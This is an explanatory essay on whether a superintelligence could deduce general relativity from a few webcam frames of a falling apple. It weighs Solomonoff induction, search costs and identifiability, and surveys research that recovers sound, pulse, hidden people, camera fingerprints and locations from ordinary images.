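Description length also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter, so a theory's lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the interpreter. That length is fixed, but it can be thousands of bits. In a language with the geometry of curved spaces built in, general relativity might be very short, and a 20-bit disadvantage could easily become an advantage.

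Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, because the predictions converge as data accumulate. They suggest putting all relevant prior knowledge, up to the whole of science, before the new data, so that the sequence is never short. Neither answer helps much with the webcam. Only the predictions converge, so two theories that predict the same pixels can stay in whatever order the language gave them. Starting with the whole of science also gives the machine far more information than three frames.

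### The cost of search

Everything so far has assumed a reasoner that can run every program, which no machine can do. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can approach the correct probabilities by running more programs for longer, but it can never calculate how close its estimates are.

Leonid Levin devised a search that a computer can carry out. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of L bits a share 2^−L of the computing time, and checks each output. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on the total time as

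2^L × (the program's running time + the time to check its output)

where L is the length of a program that solves the problem. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) presents this as the optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction. AIXI has a similar version with limits on program length and running time, whose cost Hutter puts at the order of t × 2^L, where t is the time limit.

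The factor 2^L quickly becomes absurdly large. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates the maximum number of operations that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system's operations per second to roughly its energy divided by Planck's constant. Multiplying that rate for all this matter by the age of the universe gives about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd also estimates that all man-made computers had performed around 10³¹ operations by 2001.

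| Program length | 2^L | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 103 bits | 10³¹ | All man-made computing up to 2001 |
| 399 bits | 10¹²⁰ | Lloyd's limit for the observable universe |
| 1,000 bits | 10³⁰¹ | An eighth of a kilobyte |
| 8,000 bits | 10²⁴⁰⁸ | The kilobyte in the argument about AIXI |
| 16,000 bits | 10⁴⁸¹⁶ | Hutter's lower guess for known physics |

A computer made of the whole observable universe could not run every program of 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of text, even if each program took a single step. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each doubling of speed adds only one bit to the length of the programs it can get through. A machine a billion times faster could handle programs only 30 bits longer.

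Hutter found an algorithm that avoids the factor 2^L for precisely specified problems. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus some further terms. One of these is a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, because the algorithm has to go through all shorter proofs first. The exponential time therefore goes into searching for proofs instead of programs. Hutter notes that his estimate of the time for a single proof covers writing it down, not inventing it.

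The short bridge rule also has a running-time problem, because it relied on a program that accurately simulates the universe. Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ is also his estimate of the fewest operations such a simulation could take, and no machine inside the universe could finish it in time to be useful. A real machine would have to approximate the scene in front of it, and would then have to describe the planet, the apple and the camera separately.

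### What guided search changes

These numbers don't rule out a machine finding general relativity, since Einstein found it without going through 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs.

People build theories out of parts they already have. Calculus took a long time to invent, but a physicist can now use it with a single symbol, and the same is true of vectors and curved spaces. Background knowledge therefore shortens the description of any theory that uses it. If a theory of 1,000 bits can be divided into 50 steps of 20 bits, and the searcher can tell after each step whether it was right, the search takes at most 50 × 2²⁰ trials, or about 52 million, which an ordinary computer could manage.

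Searching step by step is faster only if each step can be checked. If a wrong step looks as good as a right one until all 50 are in place, the search again has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Physicists could check many of their steps by experiment, and Einstein could test his ideas against Maxwell's equations. Three frames of an apple allow very few such checks, so an AI would have to rely mostly on mathematics to guide its search.

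The reader who made the kilobyte argument proposed a method of this kind. The machine would first build rough working models of the scene, then look for simple theories that reduce to them. If it kept finding symmetries in the working models, it might guess that symmetry also matters in the fundamental laws, and study what follows from simple symmetries. Much of modern physics has developed this way, and a fast enough mind might get far with it. Another reader doubted that a limited version of AIXI could reach quantum field theory, because an ordinary computer cannot faithfully simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time. Such a machine would probably settle on a workable approximation and, without experiments, could not isolate simpler systems to test it on.

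Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a gold standard and compare it with perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game. Nobody can do that, but the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching only small parts of the tree of possible games and discarding unpromising moves. The comparison is encouraging, but Deep Blue's programmers already knew the rules of chess and had learned from centuries of human play what a promising position looks like.

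The approximations to Solomonoff induction that people had built by 2011 were much more modest. One of the most efficient, context tree weighting, combines the predictions of an enormous number of models, but they all predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent symbols. It compresses data very well, but its models cannot express a law of gravity, so general relativity is not among the theories it ranks. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves describe the available approximations as "still either infeasible or fairly crude or limited".

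One reader asked titotal whether he was denying that AIXI could infer the laws of physics from a video, or that a physically possible superintelligence could. These claims need different arguments. AIXI's list of theories includes general relativity by definition, so the disagreement is about how high it ranks. Someone arguing that a buildable machine could infer the theory must first explain how the machine would come to consider it at all, and pointing to the shortness of the equations or the size of the video file doesn't explain that.

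## What a video of a falling apple can and cannot settle

A video of a falling apple measures only one effect of gravity, the apple's acceleration. That measurement can fit Newton's theory, general relativity, or a simple rule that everything near the ground accelerates downwards at the same rate. Whether the video favours one of them depends on how precisely it measures the fall and how much their predictions differ.

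### Measuring the fall

Suppose a webcam takes 30 sharp frames a second, and each pixel covers 2 millimetres at the apple's distance. An apple 8 centimetres across then spans 40 pixels, and a frame 480 pixels high shows just under a metre of its fall. If the apple starts from rest at the first frame, it has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 millimetres by the third.

A machine watching the video doesn't know the starting speed, so it computes the second difference, y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, where each y is the distance fallen by that frame. The starting position and speed cancel, which leaves

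g × Δt² = 9.81 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.0109 metres

where g is the acceleration and Δt is the time between frames. That is 10.9 millimetres, or about 5.5 pixels.

Suppose the machine can locate the apple's centre to within 0.1 pixels. The middle position counts twice, so the error in the second difference is √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.1, or 0.245 pixels, which is 4.5% of the second difference. If the machine initially considered g equally likely to lie in any doubling between 1 and 100 metres per second per second, the measurement provides about 4.6 bits of information about g, while the three frames take up 22 million bits.

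Three positions can't show whether the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly, and so do many other curves. A slow shutter would help, because the length of the apple's streak shows its speed in each frame. With a fourth frame, there are two second differences, and comparing them tests whether the acceleration is constant to within about 8%. The apple takes about 13 frames to cross the picture, and fitting a curve to all 13 positions gives the acceleration to within about 0.08%.

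A summary of Yudkowsky's story, reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes a more modest claim than the webcam sentence does. It suggests that a large team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration for falling bodies from one or two frames. The team would need at least four frames if they were sharp, but the claim is otherwise reasonable.

### Size, distance and strength cannot be separated

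The 4.6 bits figure assumes that the machine knows how much of the scene each pixel covers and how much time passes between frames. It needs both to convert its measurement of 5.5 pixels per frame per frame into metres per second squared, and the pixels don't supply either one.

This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data could tell two hypotheses apart, however well someone analysed them. In a simple camera, the size of an object's image depends on the object's size divided by its distance, so an apple twice as large and twice as far away looks the same. The measured acceleration in pixels is

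a = (f / Z) × g × Δt²

where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance to the apple. The video fixes only the combination on the right. A toy apple 1.3 centimetres across, falling on the Moon at a sixth of the distance, would give the same three positions as a real apple on Earth. So would a full-sized apple on the Moon filmed at about 12 frames a second.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, had to deal with this when they tested whether AI-generated videos obey gravity, because a generated video has no real metres or seconds. They put two balls in the same picture, at the same distance from the camera, and dropped them together from heights h₁ and h₂. Since h = ½gt² for each ball, the landing times satisfy

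t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

and the scale, the frame rate and g all cancel. Balls dropped from one metre and two metres land after about 13.5 and 19.2 frames on Earth, and after about 33 and 47 on the Moon. The ratio of the squares is 2 in both places. A video can therefore reveal the form of the law of falling without revealing the strength of gravity.

Anyone who already knows the strength of gravity can use it to measure lengths in a video. *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* (2019) uses the value of g to convert pixels into metres when a person runs or jumps. *Gravity-Aware Monocular 3D Human-Object Reconstruction* (2021) can recover the path of a thrown object in metres from a single camera because its equations include g in metres per second per second. Both methods require the value of g, which is what the machine watching the apple has to infer.

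Other things in the picture could supply a length. Apples are usually 7 or 8 centimetres across, and how a water drop flattens on a surface depends on a length of about 2.7 millimetres, which comes from water's surface tension, density and g. Someone who already knew these facts could use them, but three frames do not contain them.

### How close the rival theories are

Suppose the machine knows the scale and the frame rate. Under the plain rule, g is the same at every height. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, which is 6,371 kilometres down. Over one metre of height, g falls by 2 × 1 / 6,371,000, or about 3 parts in 10 million.

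General relativity makes two corrections to Newton's theory for the falling apple. The first is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and practically constant throughout the fall, so it only slightly changes the value of g, which the machine was measuring anyway. The second depends on the apple's speed, v, and is roughly v²/c², where c is the speed of light. At a few metres per second, that is about 10⁻¹⁶.

If the errors were independent, averaging enough measurements would reveal even these effects. The table gives the number of measurements needed to reduce the average's error to the size of each effect.

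| Effect | Size relative to g | Sets of three frames | Whole falls of 13 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity weakening over one metre | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| Relativistic correction for speed | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

At ten sets of three frames a second, recording 2 × 10¹⁰ sets would take about 65 years of uninterrupted falling. Recording seven million whole falls is closer to feasible, but their errors would not be independent. Air resistance reduces an apple's acceleration by around 1% by the end of a one-metre fall, tens of thousands of times more than the effect Newton predicts. The camera's scale would also have to be the same at both heights to within 3 parts in 10 million, which no webcam lens can achieve.

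Three frames can't reveal even a tiny difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories. They give only one second difference in the apple's position, and either theory can match it exactly with a suitable value for the local strength of gravity. The apple's motion therefore has practically no correlation with the choice between the two theories, a limit that *That Alien Message* accepts.

### A rocket would produce the same video

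titotal points out that the camera could be on a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate. If the ship were far from any planet and accelerated at 9.81 metres per second per second, the floor would rush up to meet the apple, and the webcam would record the same frames as on Earth.

In principle, the Earth's gravity differs from a uniform acceleration. Its strength changes with height, as the table shows, and two apples dropped side by side draw slightly together because both are heading for the centre of the Earth. If they start half a metre apart, a one-metre fall brings them about 78 nanometres closer, or 0.00004 of a pixel. Einstein explains in *Relativity* that no choice of viewpoint can make the whole of the Earth's gravitational field disappear. In general relativity, the unevenness that remains after allowing for the acceleration is the sign that spacetime is curved, but it is too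 small for the webcam to detect.

Einstein's theory of gravity started from the fact that gravity and acceleration look alike. According to *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012), he first tried to extend special relativity, his 1905 theory of space, time and motion, to cover gravity. The attempt did not fit Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate, and Einstein came to suspect that this law was the key to understanding gravity. He then imagined a person falling from the roof of a house. Anything the person lets go of stays beside them, whatever it is made of, so there seems to be no gravity in their immediate surroundings. In *Ideas and Methods*, Einstein called this "the happiest thought of my life".

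The idea that gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration is now called the equivalence principle. According to *Einstein's Happiest Moment* (2022), it became general relativity once Einstein expressed it in a form that did not depend on how anyone labels positions and times.

This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's sentence. Trying to explain why the frames cannot distinguish a planet from an accelerating rocket might well lead a machine towards general relativity. But Einstein's reasoning needed the fact that all bodies fall alike, which one apple cannot show. Two apples would show it only to within about 6%, and only for apples. Einstein also had special relativity, which gave him a reason to replace Newton's instant action at a distance, and he still did not finish the theory until 1915. The frames could suggest general relativity to the machine, but they give it no reason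 to prefer that theory to "things accelerate downwards".

### Two apples and an unseen planet

Under Newton's law of gravitation, every mass attracts every other. Yet in titotal's example, two apples fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. To a machine that knows nothing of the Earth, titotal says, this would look like evidence against the law.

Some of his figures contain slips. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

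F = Gm₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

which is close to his value. He then gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second per second, but dividing the force by 0.1 kilograms gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, compared with his 0.1, and in empty space the two would collide after about 1.2 days, compared with his five.

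His conclusion still holds, because a movement of 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of a pixel and the apples reach the ground in under half a second. But his claim that the video counts against Newton is a little too strong, since Newton's theory with a small enough value of G predicts just what the camera records. Three frames would show the apples attracting each other only if G were about ten billion times larger than it is, so they rule out only values that large.

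Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, in 1797 and 1798. He hung a rod 1.8 metres long from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a lead ball of 158 kilograms near each of them. The apparatus stood in a wooden box inside a closed shed, to keep out draughts, and he watched it through telescopes set in the walls. titotal says that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree. In fact it turned by about 0.16 degrees. (The force was about one fifty-millionth of the small balls' weight, which may be where his number came from.)

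The correct figure supports titotal's point better than his own does. A turn of 0.16 degrees moves the end of the rod by about 2.5 millimetres, which is more than a pixel on the webcam that filmed the apple. That webcam could have detected the attraction if someone had pointed it at Cavendish's balance, because the balance turned a tiny force into a visible movement, which nothing in a falling apple does.

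titotal's next argument is about the Earth. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine must suppose that something off-screen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of metres away. He says that Ockham's razor is unkind to such a theory. Readers replied that anyone would expect the world to extend beyond the edge of the picture, and that once the idea of attraction has occurred to a mind, a planet is an easy next step.

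The readers seem to have the stronger argument. If simplicity means a short description, a huge mass is only slightly less simple than a small one, since writing 10²⁵ takes only a few more bits than writing 10. The problem is that the video doesn't show which planet it was filmed on. The acceleration at the surface of a planet with mass M and radius R is GM/R², so a planet with half the Earth's radius and a quarter of its mass would give the same video. So would titotal's other candidates, such as ground that exerts a constant force on everything, or an unseen property like electric charge that draws objects down.

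titotal considers astronomical evidence for general relativity. He gives the unexplained part of the turning of Mercury's orbit as 38 arcseconds a century, close to the figure Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859. The modern value is 43. It took many years of telescope observations to establish the effect. The other classic test is the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. This would shift a star by about 1/200 of a pixel on a webcam with a 60-degree field of view, and the star would appear next to the Sun. titotal allows that the machine might do better if the video had astronomical data in the background, but a normal scene lacks the necessary precision.

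A commenter on titotal's post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* objected that titotal was treating Newton's theory as the default. Newton's theory and general relativity both predict F ≈ Gm₁m₂/r² for everyday objects, so even a machine that had somehow confirmed this formula would have no evidence for Newton over Einstein. The objection is correct, so general relativity is a candidate even without observations of Mercury's orbit, which are needed only to tell the two theories apart.

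titotal's last argument rests on his computer-generated pictures. They show that a picture can look like an apple whatever laws produced it, and that a machine should take seriously the possibility that it is looking at a simulation. They do not show that a real photograph contains equally little physics. One reader noted that a camera may accidentally record traces of real optics that a graphics program would leave out.

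### The blade of grass

Yudkowsky's other example was a bent blade of grass in a single frame. The curve of a blade drooping under its own weight depends on one number, which is its weight per unit length times the cube of its length, divided by its stiffness. The picture gives only that number. Halving both gravity and the stiffness would leave the curve unchanged, and grass in an accelerating rocket would bend the same way.

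titotal adds that the density and the internal structure of the grass are unknown too, and that cells too small for a webcam to see are what hold it upright. A machine could still learn from the grass that something pulls or pushes in one direction. That is less than the apple shows, because a still picture contains no acceleration.

### Whether light could reveal more than the fall

Several of titotal's readers thought he should have looked at the apple's surface rather than its fall. The fall provides a few bits, while the surface covers more than a thousand pixels, with shadows, highlights and perhaps drops of water. Shading in the hollow around the stalk shows that the apple is a solid object lit from above. The softness of a shadow's edge shows how wide the light source appears, which for the Sun is about half a degree. Any drops would bend light, so an AI could work out a law of refraction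 from them.

All of this is plausible, and it makes the picture far more informative than the motion alone. The readers also hoped that the machine could get from optical effects to Maxwell's equations, then to special relativity, and finally to general relativity.

The first step is the hardest because Maxwell's equations describe electric charges, currents and magnets, and a picture of an apple shows none of these in action. It shows light reflecting and bending, which more than one theory can explain. Newton thought light was made of particles that speed up when they enter water, while in the rival wave theory light slows down. Both theories give the same law for the angle at which light bends, so a photograph of a water drop fits either one. Physicists could rule out Newton's version only after Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water in 1850.

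The webcam is also too slow to show that light takes time to travel. Light crosses a metre in about 3 billionths of a second, and the time between frames is ten million times longer, so every part of the scene appears to light up at once, as it would if light travelled infinitely fast.

Even a machine that had Maxwell's equations would still have to work out special relativity. Norton, a historian of science, describes Einstein's path to the theory as mostly years of failed attempts to make electrodynamics fit the principle that physics is the same for all steadily moving observers. Einstein turned to revising the concepts of space and time only in the final weeks. A superintelligence might need far less time, but it would be starting from video frames in which the problem does not appear.

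An AI could infer physics more directly from colour. Atoms absorb and emit light at particular wavelengths, which show up as narrow lines in a spectrum, and these lines were important evidence for quantum theory. One reader suggested that a sensitive enough camera might detect the lines hydrogen leaves in sunlight.

Each webcam pixel gives at most three numbers, one per colour channel, while describing visible light in steps of one nanometre takes about 300. Each channel adds up light over a range of roughly 100 nanometres. The strongest hydrogen line in the red part of sunlight removes about as much light as a completely dark gap 0.4 nanometres wide, so it lowers the red reading by about 0.4%, or less than one grey level at a reading of 200. Averaging over many pixels could measure a change that small, but the AI could not attribute it to the line, because a slightly different filter or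 a slightly less red apple would have the same effect.

A stronger version of the reply uses the water drops, or the coloured fringes from a cheap lens, as a prism. A prism spreads the colours over many pixels, so the machine would no longer depend on three broad readings. Raindrops do the same in a rainbow, where red and violet are about 2 degrees apart. But the Sun is half a degree wide, so each point in the rainbow mixes about a quarter of the visible spectrum, or 75 nanometres, which is nearly 200 times the width of the hydrogen line. Laboratory instruments avoid this by first passing the light through a narrow slit.

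Another suggestion was that the machine might recognise the smooth curve of light given off by a hot object, which helped Max Planck towards quantum theory. The three colour channels give two ratios, red to green and blue to green, and the curve has one unknown, the temperature, so in principle one ratio is left over as a check. However, the camera's software has already rescaled the channels to make white objects look white, which adds two unknown ratios that can account for any mismatch. titotal and the reader who raised the subject of spectra ended up close to agreement, since both thought the task would be much easier with a spectrograph as well as the picture.

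### Reasons for an inverse-square law

titotal asks why the machine would choose a force that falls off as 1/r² over one that falls off as 1/r³, or that does not depend on distance at all. Readers answered that 1/r² is the natural choice in three dimensions. If an influence spreads out evenly from a point and none of it is lost on the way, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πr², so its strength at any point falls as 1/r². A machine that had worked out from the shading that space has three dimensions would probably think of this quickly.

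titotal conceded that the inverse square would be worth considering, but asked where the evidence was that gravity varies with distance at all. In three frames there is none, as the table of effects showed. The symmetry argument also leaves a lot open. It applies equally to electric forces, which follow an inverse-square law too, so it does not tell the machine that mass is what matters. It also depends on the shape of whatever is doing the pulling. Above an endless flat slab of rock, the same law gives a force that does not weaken with height. So the argument moves Newton's law up the list, which is worth something, but the video has no part in this.

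Another reader pointed out that people had found fault with Newton's physics on principle long before there was any evidence against it. Gottfried Leibniz objected to the idea of an absolute position in space, which adds something to the description of the universe without changing any prediction. So a reasoner can suspect Newton's physics is flawed without data, but still be far from having a replacement. Einstein's equations came two centuries after Leibniz's objection, and physicists learned about electricity, magnetism and light in between.

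### Inferring physics from the existence of the picture

The most ambitious reply starts from the fact that somebody made the picture. Most imaginable laws of physics would not produce people who build cameras and computers, so an AI that receives a photograph can rule out any laws under which the photograph could not have been made. On this view, even a computer-generated apple is evidence about real physics, because real physics must allow the computer and its programmer to exist.

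The readers' argument can be taken further. Life seems to need stable orbits around a star, and under a force that falls off as 1/r³ or faster, a planet would eventually spiral into its star or drift away. That favours an inverse-square law. Life also seems to need chemistry, which points to quantum mechanics. If the machine then found a reason to combine quantum mechanics with a limit on speed, general relativity would become a natural guess. One reader noted that in such a quantum theory, gravity carried by a particle with two units of a property called spin has to look like general relativity when gravity is weak.

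A physicist could respect the argument for each step, but physicists know that the steps lead to the right answer because they already know what it is. To take the steps without help, the machine would need to work out which laws allow life, and nobody knows how to do that calculation even for laws close to our own. Another reader objected similarly to a list of deductions from the apple picture, asking how the machine would think of each one without already knowing what it was supposed to find.

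The argument also depends very little on the apple. A photograph of a teapot or a text file would do as well, because the only evidence required is that somebody sent something. If the argument works, a superintelligence could get a long way towards working out physics by thinking about its own existence, and the third frame of the video would add almost nothing.

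## Facts that have been recovered from ordinary images

A falling apple provides little evidence about gravity, but ordinary pictures contain facts that nobody meant to record and nobody can see by looking. Researchers have recovered several kinds of these facts. Their work is the best evidence for the third reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that images hold far more usable information than people get out of them. How strongly it supports his sentence about the webcam depends on what the researchers, or their software, knew before they had the picture.

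### Sound from silent video

Sound is a fluctuation in air pressure, and it slightly shakes the surface of anything it hits. A loud voice moves the side of a bag of crisps by about a thousandth of a millimetre. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues filmed objects like this and recovered the sound from the pictures alone (*The Visual Microphone*, 2014). With the camera 2 metres away and 17.8 pixels covering each millimetre, the bag moved by 0.005 to 0.03 pixels, depending on the pitch.

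When an edge moves by a hundredth of a pixel, the pixels along it become very slightly lighter or darker. The software splits each frame into wave patterns of several sizes and directions, and measures how far each pattern has shifted since the first frame. It then averages the shifts over the whole object, giving more weight to areas with strong texture, because plain areas contribute mostly noise. That leaves one number per frame, and the sequence of numbers is the sound. Its signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

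D × √n / σ

where D is the motion in pixels, n is the number of pixels covering the object and σ is the image noise. The √n comes from averaging independent errors.

"The Visual Microphone" (2014) recovered speech from silent video of a bag of crisps by tracking the vibrations that sound caused in the bag. The researchers played six recorded sentences near the bag, filmed it at 2,200 frames a second, and measured the same vibrations with a laser. On an intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, speech recovered from the video scored between 0.59 and 0.77, and speech recovered with the laser scored between 0.68 and 0.76. The researchers also recovered comprehensible speech by filming a bag through soundproof glass, in daylight, from 3 or 4 metres away.

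A brick gave almost no signal, most of the sounds were loud, and greater distances need a powerful lens. A camera can also follow vibrations only up to half its frame rate. For a webcam at 30 frames a second, that is 15 cycles a second, which is too low for people to hear. Most phone cameras can be used to get around this limit because they read the sensor one row at a time, so each row records a slightly different moment. With an ordinary camera at 60 frames a second, the rows provided about 62,000 samples a second, with 30% missing, and the exposure time limited the sound to about 2,000 cycles a second. Even so, three such frames would cover only a twentieth of a second. Davis and colleagues doubt that old silent films contain enough information for their method.

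Later researchers have used special equipment. *EvMic* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a grid of lasers and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.

The 2014 method needed no training examples and no measurements of how a particular bag responds to sound. It did rely on its designers' knowledge that sound moves objects, and the speech tests used a noise filter designed around human hearing.

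### A pulse from skin colour

Software can find a person's pulse from a video of their face. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, so the face changes colour by too little for anyone to notice. The software averages the red, green and blue values of the skin in each frame, combines the three averages with a formula that cancels changes in overall brightness, and looks for the strongest rhythm.

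Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, tested a method of this kind on 218 recordings of 111 people. The method combines two standard formulas, gives less weight to rhythms that also appear in the background or the movement of the picture, and assumes heart rate changes gradually. The average error varied greatly with the type of recording.

| Recordings | People | Average error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
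| Industrial camera | 10 | 1.1 |
| Webcam | 42 | 1.9 |
| People recovering from exercise at high altitude | 10 | 2.1 |
| Handheld clips of cardiovascular patients | 47 | 8.4 |
| Phone video with varied light and movement | 2 | 8.5 |

These errors are for one reading per video. For readings taken every few seconds, the average error over all the recordings was 4.1 beats per minute, which fell to 2.3 when the software withheld the lowest-confidence fifth of readings. Neural networks can have errors below 1 beat per minute on videos from the same collection as their training data, but published errors on other collections range from 0.9 to 17.

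Movement, video compression, poor light and darker skin make the pulse harder to recover. The true heart rate can also be hard to establish, even with a contact sensor. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) compares two ways of calculating heart rate from the same contact sensor. While people were cycling, the results differed by 5.5 to 8.5 beats per minute on average, though the median difference was about 2.

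Mishra's method has no trained parts, but its design relies on a good deal of knowledge about people. It searches only for rhythms between 42 and 180 beats per minute, because human hearts beat at roughly those rates. A swaying head or a flickering lamp can produce a rhythm in the same range, and a program with no information about hearts would have no basis for singling out the pulse. It would also need many frames, since one heartbeat at 60 beats per minute spans 30 frames of video recorded at 30 frames a second.

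### People behind a corner

Someone standing flat against a wall cannot see round its end. As they step away from it in an arc, more and more of the other side comes into view. The floor near the corner receives light in the same way. At an angle θ from the line of the wall, its brightness is

V + ∫₀^θ H(φ) dφ

where V is the light from the visible side and H(φ) is the light from the hidden side in direction φ. The rate at which brightness changes with θ is therefore H(θ), so the floor contains a picture of the hidden scene, one pixel high.

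Bouman, Ye and colleagues (2017) used this in *Turning Corners into Cameras* to detect people they could not see. A person walking behind the wall changes the brightness of the floor by about 0.1%, or 0.2 grey levels in a pixel with a value of 200. The software converts the video to a view from directly above and subtracts the average frame to remove the floor's own pattern. It then estimates H for each direction, assuming that neighbouring directions have similar values.

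The method produces plots of direction against time, in which a reader can count one or two people and follow their movements. It worked on carpet, tile and brick, and outdoors as rain began to fall. Compressed video from an iPhone 5s gave the noisiest plots, but they still showed the main features of the person's path. The evidence consists of examples like these, with no overall success rate.

A single corner gives direction but not distance. The researchers used the two edges of a doorway to triangulate distance, but in real rooms they traced the paths by hand and their distance estimates had large errors. Seidel, Murray-Bruce and colleagues (*Two-Dimensional Non-Line-of-Sight Scene Estimation from a Single Edge Occluder*, 2020) later reconstructed hidden scenes in two dimensions from one photograph of the floor by accounting for how light weakens with distance.

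The method subtracts the average frame of the video, which would also remove anyone who stood still throughout. The signal also fades faster once the person is more than about 10 metres from the corner. The method needs no examples of hidden people, but the software must be given the corner's location and a description of how light travels past it.

### The camera that took a photograph

Small manufacturing flaws make each point on a sensor read slightly too high or too low, always by the same proportion. The resulting pattern is different for every sensor and is present in every picture the camera takes. To extract it, software removes the noise from a photograph, giving a clean version D, and subtracts that from the original to leave a residual R. Over many photographs from one camera, it estimates the pattern K, the camera's fingerprint, as

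K = ΣRD / ΣD²

It then tests whether the residual of a new photograph matches K better than it matches shifted copies of K.

For years, the standard way to link a photograph to a camera was to match the noise pattern left by the camera's sensor, known as PRNU. This method is much less reliable for modern phones, because their software adds patterns that are the same in every phone of a given model. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) reported high false-alarm rates on recent devices, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traced some false matches to diagonal patterns in pictures from Samsung phones.

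Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. They used 20 photographs from each phone to estimate its fingerprint and 20 more as tests. They set the passing score so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would pass. The usual method matched 11–53% of photographs to the right phone, depending on the model and software version. When the researchers subtracted the average score for other phones of the same model, the range rose to 44–94%.

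The fingerprint is still there, but the method is not ready for forensic use. A false-match rate of 5% is far too high, the researchers compared at most six phones at a time, and the new score assumes that the right phone is among the candidates. The method also needs reference photographs, because without them the fingerprint in a single picture can't be told apart from other noise.

### Sex and race in medical images

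In the cases so far, the researchers knew the physical cause before they looked for its trace, but in 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google obtained a result that nobody could explain. They trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, labelled with facts about the patients. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the network estimated a patient's age with an average error of 3.26 years and scored 0.97 for identifying sex. The 0.97 means that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Later papers sometimes describe this as 97% accuracy, which is a different measure. The network scored 0.71 for smoking, where guessing would score 0.5.

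Neural networks can predict a person's age and sex from photographs of the retina. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* describes such predictions as "previously inconceivable even to clinicians who dedicated their careers to examining retinas". *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, published in 2025, cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from these photographs. Researchers have used heat maps to see which parts of the picture most affect a network's prediction, but they have not yet identified the features it relies on.

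*Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of a study that Gichoya and colleagues published in 2022, reports that standard neural networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, which clinical experts cannot do. The networks could still do it when the researchers cropped the images, corrupted them or added noise. The preprint warns that if a system used this ability to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell.

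These networks learned from labeled images. Poplin's team used about 1.8 million retinal photographs and adjusted the network until its outputs agreed with the patients' records. The 2025 paper used far fewer because it started from networks already trained on other pictures. A network trained this way can infer only the kinds of facts its labels covered. And since nobody knows which features it uses, it is hard to predict when it will fail on pictures from a different clinic or camera.

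### The location of a photograph

Plants, buildings, road markings and shop signs differ from place to place and are often visible in photos, but few people know enough places to work out a photo's location from them. In 2023, PIGEON, a system Stanford students built specifically to locate photos, beat a leading player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people place street scenes on a map. General models that accept both text and pictures can now attempt the same task without special training.

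*ERGeoBench* (2026) tested nine such models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, naming the right city about 51% of the time and the right street about 5% of the time. *Learning to Wander* (2026) used a different test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest distance error, 134 kilometres. If that figure is an average, a few guesses on the wrong continent could account for much of it, and the typical error would be smaller. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

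A circle with a radius of 134 kilometres covers about one part in 2,600 of the Earth's land, so picking it out takes about 11 bits of information. A photograph can easily contain that much information about where it was taken. It is harder to know what thousands of places look like, which the models learned from an enormous collection of pictures and text.

The model's training data may also include the test photographs, or others taken on the same street. Google doesn't publish a full list of that data, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than inference. Testing with photographs taken after training ended would ensure that the model hadn't seen them before, though it would still be relying on earlier pictures of similar places. A correct answer exposes a location that someone wants to keep secret, whether the model remembered it or inferred it.

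### What the researchers already knew

These cases strongly support the third reading, because people had walked past corners for thousands of years, and doctors had studied retinal photographs for more than a century, without noticing any of this. They also give some support to the fourth reading, that a machine could act on what it learned, because it could use a private conversation or the location of a house.

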